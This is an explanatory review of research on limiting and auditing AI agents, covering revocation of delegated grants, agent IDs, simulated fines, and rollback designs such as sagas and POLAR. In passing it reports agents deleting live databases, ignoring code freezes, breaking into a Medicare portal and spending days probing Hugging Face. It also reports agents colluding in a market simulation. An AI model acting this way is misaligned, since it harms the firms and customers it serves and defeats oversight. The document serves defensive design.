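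Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of measurements. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security warnings, 44% of them critical. Most of the warnings were about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Because the warnings are about security weaknesses, they are indirect evidence about audits.

The second set concerns Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed record that reveals later changes. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, the firm in the earlier calculation would get about 24 false alarms from its 2,000 actions a day, which its staff could easily review. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a weak reason not to keep such records. Aegis recorded which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

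The third set of experiments tests what an auditor can recover when logs are missing. The method hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes it. With four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of text fragments to the right agent. When Nian and colleagues removed all the agents' names, a separate measure of agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. The method works only if the signal was set up beforehand, and it can't show whether anyone broke a rule.

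Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and haven't yet fully audited a working system. They also examined only open-source projects, so commercial agents may keep better or worse records.

### Organisations, incentives and disputed facts

In each of these experiments, one group of researchers controlled the agents and held the logs. After a real accident, the wholesaler, the cloud provider and the grocers would each hold a different part of the evidence. Nian and colleagues list reaching a joint verdict from such partial records as an unsolved problem.

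The simulated accidents also end early. In Wang and colleagues' main runs, the median session lasted three to 12 turns, depending on the model. The runs stop before any customer reads the damaged records or any manager has to decide whether to shut down a profitable service. The tests can therefore measure how often an agent does damage, but not how long organisations take to notice the damage or how much of it they repair.

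Nobody in these experiments gains from a particular verdict. The experts who labelled TraceElephant could settle their disagreements by discussion because they had no money at stake. A supplier and a customer who each stand to lose from the answer would have reason to withhold records or argue for the rule that favours them. OpenAI, for example, decided which parts of the Hugging Face incident METR could examine.

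The harm itself is seldom in dispute either. Wang and colleagues wrote a program defining each harm before the agents started. They excluded the television season because its sources conflicted, which makes sense in a study of causes but removes the kind of case that contestation is meant to settle. Researchers could test contestation more closely by planting a fault in a shared system, giving two teams different parts of the log and paying each team for a ruling in its favour. They could then measure how often an arbitrator found the real fault, and how long it took.

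## Limits on what an agent may do, and how they have been tested

When Wang and colleagues recreated reported accidents, most of the harm still occurred if they repeated a rule to the agent, but checks outside the model prevented nearly all of it. Such checks work even when an agent misreads its task or ignores an instruction. However, each kind of check stops only certain actions, and some kinds would have allowed the wholesaler's nightly job.

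### How each limit works

Least privilege is hard to apply because a firm has to know in advance what access a task needs, but an agent works out its method only after it receives the goal. An agent with too little access stops and asks for more, while excess access may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

An agent proves its permissions with a credential. A permanent password works for anyone who finds it, and the PocketOS agent found one. A better credential names one agent and one task and expires when the task should be over. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, also describes designs in which a separate program holds the credentials, checks each request against the agent's grant and carries out the operation itself. The agent never receives those credentials, so it can't misuse them, but it can still find a password that somebody left in a file.

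Caps limit how much an agent can spend, how fast it can act and how many subagents it can start. A cap on speed also limits the harm done before anyone notices. If an agent can spend at most $20 an hour, six hours of bad purchases waste at most $120. The cap has to count effects, because a limit of ten commands an hour would still have let the PocketOS agent delete the whole database with one command. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes a limit on the depth of delegation. A depth limit alone doesn't cap the number of subagents, since an agent allowed only one level of delegation could still start a hundred.

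A firm can protect its backups by letting one account change live data and another delete the backups. Only the second account must be able to change how long backups are kept. Otherwise, an agent using the first account could shorten that period to an hour, after which the backups would be deleted automatically.

An approval gate holds an action until someone approves it. The approval should cover only the exact action shown, so an agent that changes the command must ask again. *Overlaying Governance* describes a stricter version in which several principals must agree, such as two out of three managers.

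An automatic halt, like those used in share trading, stops the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, recommend a gentler form that adjusts an agent's authority according to its observed behaviour and signs of risk.

| Limit | Effect on the wholesaler's nightly job |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Prevents it, if the firm withholds the power to change access rules |
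| Expiring credential | Stops it only if the job runs on the agent's own credential |
| Spending cap | None, because the job saves money |
| Cap on deleted records | Stops most of the deletion, if the cap covers scheduled jobs |
| Separate control of backups | Lets the job run but keeps the detailed entries recoverable |
| Approval | Prevents it, if the request mentions the deletion and the manager reads it |
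| Automatic halt | Interrupts it, if someone thought to set a threshold for deletions |

### A 500-dollar grant

Suppose at nine on Monday morning the wholesaler's manager gives an agent $500 to spend on data services, with permission to read and change the delivery records for one day. The agent may pass part of this money and permission to subagents, and they may delegate once more. The agent starts subagents A and B, and A starts subagent C.

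| Holder | Receives | Passes on | Keeps | Access to records | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | $500 | $350 | $150 | Read and change, all months | Tuesday 9:00 |
| Subagent A | $200 | $50 | $150 | Read and change, March only | Monday 17:00 |
| Subagent B | $150 | Nothing | $150 | Read only, all months | Monday 13:00 |
| Subagent C | $50 | Nothing | $50 | Read only, March only | Monday 15:00 |

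Nobody in the chain can pass on more access than they have, or pass it on for longer than they have it. If C tries to delete an entry, the record system blocks the deletion, whatever A told C to do. A can still ruin the March records, because narrowing a grant limits what can be damaged but doesn't prevent mistakes within those limits.

Spending limits require a further rule because several subagents can read the same file, but only one can spend a given dollar. If the main agent gave each of three subagents a credential for "up to $200", each credential would be narrower than the original grant, but together they would allow $600 of spending. The payment system must either subtract each share when the agent delegates it, as in the table, or check every purchase against one running total.

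Without such rules, a chain of delegation can drift from what the principal wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem and gives the example of an agent that receives the subtask "summarize" and inherits permission to change files. Each step has a valid credential, but the final action no longer matches the original authorisation. Several proposals would record the whole chain, narrow its permissions at each step and tie it to a particular task. The paper describes this approach as an intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a consensus.

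### Withdrawing the first grant

At eleven o'clock the manager cancels the grant. All four agents should now lose the authority that came from it, although she dealt with only one of them.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs of a successful stop are insufficient. Suppose C placed a $50 order at 10:55 that the seller will process at noon. By 11:05, the main agent's program has ended, its credential no longer works, and the service that manages its tasks has acknowledged the cancellation. The seller still has the order and charges the wholesaler at noon. A scheduled job, or a second credential issued before eleven, could survive in the same way.

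Zhu and Wang's remedy has three parts. First, a central record marks the grant as ended, and nobody can create new authority from it. Second, every service that could carry out an action installs a "fence", a check that refuses anything that depends on the old grant. Third, the services account for everything they accepted before installing the fence and for every message still travelling between them. The manager then learns that the old authority is exhausted, that some of it is still active, or that its status can't be determined. If the seller offers no way to query or block an order, she can't determine the status by waiting longer.

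A fence can't recall a payment the seller has already taken, so the wholesaler would need a refund. Zhu and Wang tested the design on a few simulated cases, with no real service providers. In two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that ended the grant without fences, an action scheduled earlier still took effect. The action was blocked in two runs with fences, in one with a restart and in one with an outdated process. These tests check the logic, but cloud companies and sellers would still have to build the fences.

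Shared subagents complicate the cancellation. Suppose B also works for the finance department under a separate grant. If the wholesaler stops everything below the main agent, it interrupts finance's work too. *VERA* (2026) handles this by treating the grants as a network G and the cancelled grant as one link e. The agents that should lose their authority are

reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e}),

which means those that a valid chain of grants reached before the cancellation and that none reaches afterwards. The main agent, A and C lose their authority, and B keeps what finance gave it. *VERA* also warns that a firm that searches only its own register will miss subagents at other companies. Zhu and Wang add that B must not finish the manager's task on finance's authority unless finance's grant covers that task and the system records the switch.

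*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that cancelling an agent's authority doesn't by itself release the principal at common law. If the wholesaler has presented the agent as authorised, a seller who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the cancellation can still hold the wholesaler to the order. The paper proposes sending the cancellation directly to each trading partner's system and recording when it arrives. A contract could then settle who bears any losses between the cancellation and its arrival.

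### Infrastructure outside the agent

The wholesaler can limit what its own systems do, but it can't make a seller do the same. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by who governs the agents. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations agree on common rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them all.

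The second and third settings need shared systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents affect their surroundings. The paper compares training an agent to behave well to teaching people to drive, and agent infrastructure to the traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras that safe traffic also depends on. It proposes nine kinds of infrastructure, which serve to attribute actions, shape interactions and respond to harm.

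| Function | Infrastructure | What it would do | A weakness that Chan and colleagues name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Link an agent or its actions to a person or company | Threatens anonymity and privacy |
| Attribution | Certification | Back up claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use | Certifiers may be careless or captured |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Identify one running agent and connect subagents to their creator | Attackers may steal IDs or use them to choose targets |
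| Interaction | Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic from people's | Misses agents that don't use the channel |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Flag actions and let someone intervene | People may ignore frequent flags |
| Interaction | Communication protocols | Let agents exchange messages and warnings | Can spread spam and malicious code |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Enforce agreements, for example through escrow | May harm people outside the agreement |
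| Response | Incident reporting | Collect reports from people and agents | Attackers may flood it with false reports |
| Response | Rollbacks | Void or undo actions | Cannot undo physical harm |

Some of these measures would have helped in earlier cases. With an agent ID, Transluce might have been able to identify whose agents had tried to enter the Canadian and American government websites. A service with a separate agent channel could close that channel during an attack and keep serving people. Ordinary login credentials are a poor substitute for agent IDs, because each works with only one service and can't connect an agent's actions across several.

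A certificate can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it. Agent certificates could similarly attract careless deployers if the certifier is paid by the firms it certifies.

Adoption is another obstacle. A firm can benefit from an oversight layer even if no other firm has one, but an agent ID has little value until the websites the agent visits can read it. Chan and colleagues list research directions but did not test them together.

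### Thin and thick identity

Identity binding links each action to a human principal. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call this link "thin" identity in *How to Count AIs* and argue that the law also needs "thick" identity, a way to tell agents apart as lasting units with stable goals.

In one fictional example, someone lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI visits, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's Wi-Fi. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection. Thin identity would let investigators trace that agent to a person and ask whether the person was malicious or careless.

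Arbel and colleagues give two reasons why holding the person behind an agent liable isn't enough. The person may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a careful person may have been unable to predict what the agent would do. When an employee attacks someone, the law can punish the employee as well as the employer, because the employee was best placed to prevent the attack. If AI agents pursue goals of their own, a penalty that sets those goals back might deter them too, but only if it falls on the right agent. That is hard to ensure when agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear.

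Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it would need a digital certificate for each official act. Its AI managers could pass limited permissions to other agents, much as the main agent does in the $500 example. The managers would need the company's money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave as single agents that respond to the threat of having to pay damages.

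This is a prediction about how such companies would develop, and it depends on agents having goals they try to protect. Kolt's doubts about fines and conflicts of interest apply here too. The certificate also works better for some actions than for others. A seller can refuse a contract that lacks one, but the Wi-Fi connection required only default passwords, so an agent could make it without showing anyone a certificate. Investigators would then depend on logs again.

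In the wholesaler's case, thin identity would give the grocers most of what they need, since they want to know which company must answer for the missing records. Thick identity would matter more if the wholesaler had taken every reasonable precaution and the same agent later caused trouble for other customers.

### Rules that held while the agents failed

A limit outside the agent should hold however badly the agent reasons. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tested this in Copperhollow, a simulated mining settlement where five agents draw water, dig ore and haul it. A program checks each attempted action against the actual state of the settlement, not the agent's beliefs, and either accepts it into a permanent record or refuses it and gives a reason. Marsden and colleagues kept these rules in force while they damaged or replaced the agents' reasoning.

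| Change to the agents | Effect on their work | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the filter on what they remember | Stored beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021, and accepted actions fell from 16.7 to 5.7 a run | Stayed consistent, with no invalid attempts to refuse |
| Shut them down in mid-task | Work resumed 20 simulated minutes later | Restored their duties and accepted no work twice |
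| Replaced them all with a language model | Accepted actions in a quiet run rose from 16–18 to 321–429 | Received 2,581 claims of finished work, none of them false |
| Gave them a false belief about a load of ore | They made roughly 900 futile attempts a run | Refused all 5,455 attempts |

The last row reports the most demanding test. The agents believed in a load of ore that didn't exist and tried all week to act on that belief, but the record never showed any such work. The check on false claims of finished work had nothing to refuse because every claim was true, so Marsden and colleagues describe that property as held but not load-tested.

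A sceptic could say that the test only showed a program refusing invalid actions, as it was built to do. The paper replies that databases are also designed to stay consistent, and that people still need to test whether they do so under load. That is reasonable, but the errors in this test were easy to catch. Moving ore that doesn't exist contradicts a fact in the record, but a program of this kind would have accepted the wholesaler's deletion, because the entries existed and the altered access rule allowed the job to delete them. The agents in Copperhollow also had no incentive to look for a way around the rules, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days looking for one. Most of the conditions had only three runs, all in one simulated world.

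An attempted action can cause problems even when it is refused. When another party had reserved a resource, the original agents tried to use it about 41 times a run, while the language model stopped after one to three attempts. A firm could count refusals and alert someone when there are many. At the Medicare portal, where nobody acted on repeated refusals, such an alert might have revealed the agent before it got in.

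Enforcement also depends on the evidence behind it. In a separate set of runs, Marsden and colleagues had the settlement's tribunal investigate 107 collapses that saboteurs had caused. In the first version, warnings about a mine face carried no record of the earlier reading they had replaced, and the tribunal blamed an innocent party in 44 cases. When the warnings included that record, it did so in four. When the researchers later corrupted the record, wrongful blame rose about tenfold, yet the number of verdicts stayed normal and one routine health indicator improved. A firm that fines or halts agents automatically could likewise penalize the wrong ones and see nothing unusual in its reports.

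### Fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a market experiment in which agents had a reason to break the rules. Two language-model agents ran rival firms that sold the same two goods. In each round they chose how much of each good to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The agents could not message each other, but each could earn more if they divided the market so that each firm dominated one good.

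One group of pairs had no rules against this. A second group received a written ban. A third faced published rules and a program that enforced them, with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then suspension. Firms that returned to competition could earn credits that reduced their penalties. The design follows a simple condition for deterrence,

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that a violation leads to punishment, S is the expected loss from the punishment and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra $300 a round and the program catches it half the time, the penalty must cost at least $600.

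| Result over 90 runs per group | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and pairs running GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. This matches the accidents in which agents ignored a code freeze or a project rule. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. This partly answers Kolt's doubt about incentives, because agents told to maximise profit did respond to fines. The problem of thick identity didn't arise, though, because each firm was one fixed agent that couldn't copy itself or leave.

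The published penalties didn't deter most agents from the start. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so much of the improvement came from punishing violations as they occurred. It detected collusion largely by measuring how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market became, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same kinds of measure to judge success. Agents might learn to stay below the thresholds while still limiting competition. The 16% fall in profit doesn't show whether they did, because it includes the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this behaviour and that their two-firm market leaves out contracts, hidden information and new competitors.

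### What the limits cost

The evidence on whether limits make agents less useful is mixed. With confirmation, one of the five models Wang and colleagues tested finished a smaller share of its tasks, but the other four finished a larger share. Firms made lower profits in the market experiment, but much of the lost profit would have come at their customers' expense.

Automatic checks can run with little overhead, and the tool-call checker that Nian and colleagues built caused almost no delay. Chan and colleagues point out that more capable AI monitors cost more to run, which may tempt firms to use weaker ones. Deciding who may do what, and keeping those decisions up to date, probably costs more than running the checks, but none of these experiments measured that cost.

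Human approval takes a lot of time if it covers every action. For the firm in the earlier calculation, whose agents take 2,000 actions a day, spending ten seconds on each approval would take more than five and a half hours a day. If the firm requires approval only for its 16 or so irreversible actions, a manager can spend three minutes on each and finish in under an hour. This depends on classifying actions correctly, and a deletion may look reversible when the agent schedules it.

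Asking people for approval less often might also make them less likely to approve out of habit. Chan and colleagues expect people to ignore flags that come too often, and people in Anthropic's test caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Claude's users reject overall plans more often than single commands, but that doesn't show whether they reject the right plans.

### Whether to refuse full autonomy

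A stricter policy would refuse agents full autonomy, so that none could take a consequential action unless a person had the chance to understand it and stop it. The main argument is that limits only work if someone foresees what needs limiting. A firm can cap spending and deletions and still overlook a harmful sequence of permitted steps, as the wholesaler did. A person who sees the sequence may recognise the danger even if no rule describes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Reid and colleagues summarise it, found that agents' failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. Refusing full autonomy also keeps responsibility meaningful, since with thin identity, the principal named may have had no chance to prevent the harm.

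Arbel and colleagues, however, argue that the whole point of delegation is to have decisions made without review, and that the burden of constant surveillance could outweigh an agent's benefits. In Anthropic's records, many tool calls already run with nobody involved at the time, and most of these are probably harmless. Requiring a human reviewer may also add little safety, since people in Anthropic's test stopped far fewer dangerous commands than an automated classifier did. Some harm also happens too fast for a person to stop, which is why an exchange's computers, rather than its staff, halted trading in the E-Mini in 2010.

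The accidents at PocketOS and Replit don't fall clearly on either side. Both agents worked for people who were present and could have stopped them, so a rule against full autonomy might have allowed them. But neither agent was blocked from deleting live data. This favours judging each of an agent's powers separately, as *Delegation Rights* (2026) does for agents that act inside a user's online accounts. Under its proposal, the user would authorise one task at a time, could withdraw permission without closing the account, and would have to confirm high-risk actions separately.

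The case for refusing an agent permission to act is strongest where the other limits cannot work. If an agent can cause permanent harm in a system with no backup, no containment and no affordable way to compensate the victims, the only useful check is one made before the agent acts. A person who approves requests by habit would not provide that check, so the firm would have to make approvals rare enough for someone to read them or withhold the power from the agent entirely.

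## Reversible actions: designs, tests and limits

A firm that requires human approval only for permanent actions has to know which actions are permanent. A booking, an e-mail and a deletion may each take an agent one command, but undoing them takes very different amounts of work.

### Restoring the agent and restoring the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is what the agent has in its context, including its instructions, its reasoning and the results it has received. A program can always restore an earlier epistemic state by deleting everything after a chosen point in the context. The world state is what the agent has changed outside itself, such as files, bookings and sent messages. Deleting text from the context does not undo these changes.

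If a program restores only an agent's context or only its environment, the two no longer match. If only the context goes back to a point before the agent booked a flight, the agent has a ticket it doesn't know about. If only the files go back, the agent may rely on a file that no longer exists. The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves both before each action and restores them together. It also extracts lessons from the failed attempt and stores them separately, so that the agent is less likely to repeat the failure. For example, it could keep the lesson that a door needs a key, but not the claim that the agent is holding the key, because the restoration put the key back.

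This method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on benchmarks of long tasks. Researchers can restore everything in a benchmark because they run the whole environment. But an agent that books travel works in systems that belong to airlines and hotels, so it can only ask for a cancellation.

### Classes of reversibility

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by their effect on the state of the world. An action is idempotent if it leaves the world unchanged, reversible if another action undoes it exactly, compensable if another action makes the result acceptable, and irreversible if no action can do either with reasonable effort or expense. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes, R0 to R4, and suggests how freely an agent should act in each. The table applies both sets of definitions to the same actions.

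| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Idempotent | R0, no effect: act alone |
| Edit a private file after saving a copy | Reversible | R1, restorable: act, then notify |
| Book a ticket that has a cancellation fee | Compensable | R2, compensable: ask, or use an approved budget |
| Change an access right | Reversible, if the old setting is known | R3, hard to recover: ask each time |
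| E-mail information to an outsider | Compensable, by sending a correction | R4, irreversible: never act alone |
| Delete the only copy of some data | Irreversible | R4, irreversible: never act alone |

The two schemes differ most in how they treat a sent e-mail. Zhai and colleagues ask whether a later message can repair the harm, while Waghmare and Sufi treat the disclosure as permanent. A correction is enough if the e-mail gave the wrong arrival time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis.

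They also differ on access rights. An engineer at the wholesaler could tighten the loosened access rule in seconds, but that would not undo anything other processes may have done under it in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi put all access changes in R3, so under their policy the second subagent would have had to ask first. They also require more than an exact inverse for R1. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the principal must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change.

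To compare whole tasks, Zhai and colleagues define a reversibility ratio,

ρ = (idempotent and reversible tools) ÷ (all tools available for the task).

Suppose a travel agent has ten tools. Six only look things up, one edits a private calendar, and three make bookings or send e-mails. Its ratio ρ is 0.7. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions that cause an unavoidable loss if plans change. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. The ratio depends on which tools the agent has and not on how often it uses them, so it is the same whether the agent sends e-mails all day or once a month.

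The ratio can also be high simply because many of an agent's tools only read data. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Of these, 333 have no effect and 31 are restorable, which gives a ratio of 0.68. But of the 203 tools that change something, only 15% are restorable and 57% are irreversible.

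### Transactions and sagas

Database designers have worked on undo for decades. Their basic tool is the transaction, a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. When a bank moves $100 between two accounts, the database subtracts it from one and adds it to the other. If the computer fails between the two steps, the database cancels the subtraction, and other users never see the half-finished state.

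This works well for changes that take milliseconds in a single database. But an agent may take an hour to arrange a trip across several companies' systems, and no airline would freeze its seats that long while the agent compares hotels.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long-running work. A saga consists of short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, which take effect immediately. Each has a compensating action, C₁ for T₁ and so on. If the saga fails after step j, the system carries out

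T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Compensating actions offset the steps of a task in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The disadvantage is that other people can see and act on the unfinished work. A compensating action also doesn't have to restore the exact earlier state.

### A trip booked and cancelled

Suppose an agent arranges for an employee to attend a trade fair and visit a client nearby. It books a $400 flight and a $450 hotel room through a travel site, pays the site $850, and e-mails the client the arrival time. It then tries to register for the fair, which is full, so it cancels the trip as a saga would.

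| Original step, latest first | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail to the client | Send a correction | The client may have moved other meetings |
| $850 payment | Request a refund | A $17 card fee, and several days without the money |
| Hotel booking | Cancel | Nothing, if the deadline for free cancellation hasn't passed |
| Flight booking | Cancel | A $60 fee |

The firm ends up with $773 of its $850. A real travel site might refund the payment only after the bookings are cancelled, so designers can't always use strict reverse order. Compensating actions can fail too. If the hotel's system is down, the agent has to keep trying, and the deadline for free cancellation may pass in the meantime.

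Users often want to change only part of a plan. Suppose the fair has room, but the manager asks for a different hotel after the agent has sent the e-mail. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule called earliest-conflict rollback. The agent finds the first compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new instruction, keeps everything before it, and undoes that step and what followed. Here the agent would keep the flight and avoid the $60 fee.

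They tested the rule on StreamBench, a set of simulated tasks in travel, event planning and report publishing, each with 12 to 15 steps. During the run, a change of plan contradicted a step the agent had already taken. The main test had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, and another AI model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the change | Quality | Completed steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
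| Agent knew about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Earliest-conflict rollback discarded far less work than a full restart, and the difference in quality was within the range of chance. It used more computation, about 137,000 tokens a run compared with 117,000. The low number of discarded steps suggests that changes usually arrived just after the step they contradicted, so a later change would probably waste more work. The advantage over undoing nothing shrank to 0.03 points with a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini. Because the tools were simulated, the test provides little evidence about sellers who delay or refuse refunds.

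### SagaLLM, STRATUS and POLAR

In a hand-built saga, a programmer writes each compensating action in advance, but an agent that composes its own plan needs another source for these actions. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that repair damage after a failure and presents a third that tries to prevent it.

SagaLLM, by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the work. If a step fails, the system runs them in reverse order. However, the model may write a compensating action that doesn't work, and the firm could discover this only when it needs the action.

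STRATUS is a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems. It groups repairs into limited transactions, saves a checkpoint for each, and keeps a list of the actions taken. A severity score determines whether to keep a repair or have an "undo agent" reverse it. This design suits operators that control the systems they repair, but the score reflects only the damage it was designed to measure.

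POLAR checks an action before the agent takes it. A person first records how each tool's effects could be undone, and a program then looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse the proposed one. It scores each reversing step from 0 to 1:

- An exact inverse scores w, the recorder's confidence in it.
- A compensating action scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
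- An action with an irreversible or outside effect scores 0.

The sequence gets the lowest score among its steps, and POLAR refuses the action if that score is below 0.80. A cancellation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855 and passes. An action that also ships goods to a customer would score 0 if the recorder had listed the shipment as an outside effect.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They ran six models in each setting, with 150 runs for every combination, and compared POLAR with agents that had no safeguard. They measured task reward, which reflects how well the agent handled the customer's request.

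| Setting | Models that did better with POLAR | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

The shop's agents often did worse because POLAR blocked returns and exchanges. These actions have outside effects and can be hard to reverse, but they may still be what the customer wants.

It is also unclear whether searching for an undo contributed anything. For one model in the airline setting, Kang and colleagues tested a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline's tools had none, so this version refused nearly every change, yet it improved the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The weaker models may have gained simply because something stopped them from acting. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reward doesn't measure prevented harm and that they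 still need to compare POLAR with a plain blocker.

The test also included a safeguard called saga_lite, which borrows SagaLLM's register of compensating actions. It beat the unprotected agents in seven of the 18 combinations, one fewer than POLAR. Because saga_lite is a simplified adaptation, this result doesn't show how well SagaLLM itself would perform.

### How much research covers rollback

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information or other state between sessions. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, and only 27 provide any rollback mechanism.

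Even the 27 works cover three different operations. Some restore a fact in the agent's memory, some compensate for a partly finished workflow, and some undo an effect outside the system, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues warn that the last kind is rarer than the total suggests. For the cancelled trip, restoring the agent's memory would not affect the flight or the hotel.

The exact count is uncertain, because in a sample coded twice, the coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as covering rollback. But even triple the count, 81, would be far below 269. The search also looked for work on rollback and deletion, so a focus on mainstream memory research can't easily explain the gap.

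Ding and colleagues discuss recovery designs, including SagaLLM, but found no work in their collection that reports how often recovery succeeds after stored information is corrupted, or what it costs. Their collection ends in June 2026, before Waghmare and Sufi published their tests of file and database recovery. A firm choosing between recovery systems can therefore compare their designs but has few measurements of how well they work.

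### Delaying the permanent step

Zhai and colleagues argue that better planning can't remove the burden of undoing an action once the agent has taken it. Designers can reduce that burden by adding ways to cancel or by moving irreversible steps later. In the travel example, if the agent had tried to register for the fair first, it would have found that the fair was full before booking anything, and would have had nothing to undo.

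The right order isn't always obvious, so some designs delay the effect instead. With staging, the agent prepares a change in a draft or a copy, and the system applies it later. The e-mail to the client could wait in an outbox until the whole trip is confirmed. With escrow, a third party holds the $850 until the airline and hotel have confirmed the bookings, and returns it if they don't. A cancellation window, which many hotels offer, lets the action take effect but keeps it cheap to cancel for a fixed time.

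A window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. Suppose the time to notice a mistake follows an exponential distribution with an average of m. The share of mistakes noticed within a window of length w is then

1 − e^(−w/m).

If people take a day on average to notice a mistake, they catch 86% of mistakes within a 48-hour window. If they take two weeks on average, they catch 13%, and the window would have to last four weeks for them to catch 86%.

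It also matters whether the delay comes before an action takes effect or only before the effect becomes permanent. If the wholesaler's nightly job had moved the old entries to a holding area for thirty days, the firm could have restored them. But the grocers' ordering system would still have found two thirds of the entries missing at six on Tuesday. To protect the grocers, the job would have had to wait before changing the live records, and somebody would have had to use that time to check the change.

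Waiting also delays correct actions. A firm that takes 16 irreversible actions a day and holds each one for 48 hours has 32 waiting at any time. That may be acceptable for deletions, but if most are replies to customers, those customers wait two extra days.

### Disclosure and reliance

A delay doesn't help once an agent has sent information to outsiders. Waghmare and Sufi put such disclosure in R4 even if the sender can delete the message, because deleting it doesn't make the recipient forget it. Ding and colleagues describe a conflict between deletion and audit within a firm's own systems. A log that nobody can alter is good evidence, but the firm can't delete personal data from it on request.

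A third party may also have acted on the mistake. The client in the travel example may have turned down another meeting, and one of the grocers' suppliers sold its spare goods elsewhere. Exchanges were able to cancel share trades after the 2010 crash partly because most of the money hadn't yet moved. An agent's booking or order usually has no built-in delay before payment.

The definitions of compensation make this problem easy to overlook. Zhai and colleagues call an action compensable if the result is acceptable under the user's new instructions. Waghmare and Sufi's definition requires that the principal accept any remaining difference. Under either definition, the firm can regard the cancelled trip as settled for $77, although that figure leaves out the client's lost meeting.

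### Work done since the mistake

Rollback can destroy correct work that people have done since the backup. If the wholesaler's engineers restored Sunday's copy of the delivery records on Wednesday, they would erase the entries for three days of real deliveries.

In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on small text files, an agent edited a file and then someone else changed it. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the later change in all eight cases. A three-way merge compares that copy with both the agent's version and the current one to remove only the agent's edit. It worked in all four cases where the two changes were in different paragraphs. In the other four, both changes were to the same line, so the program left the file as it was for a person to resolve.

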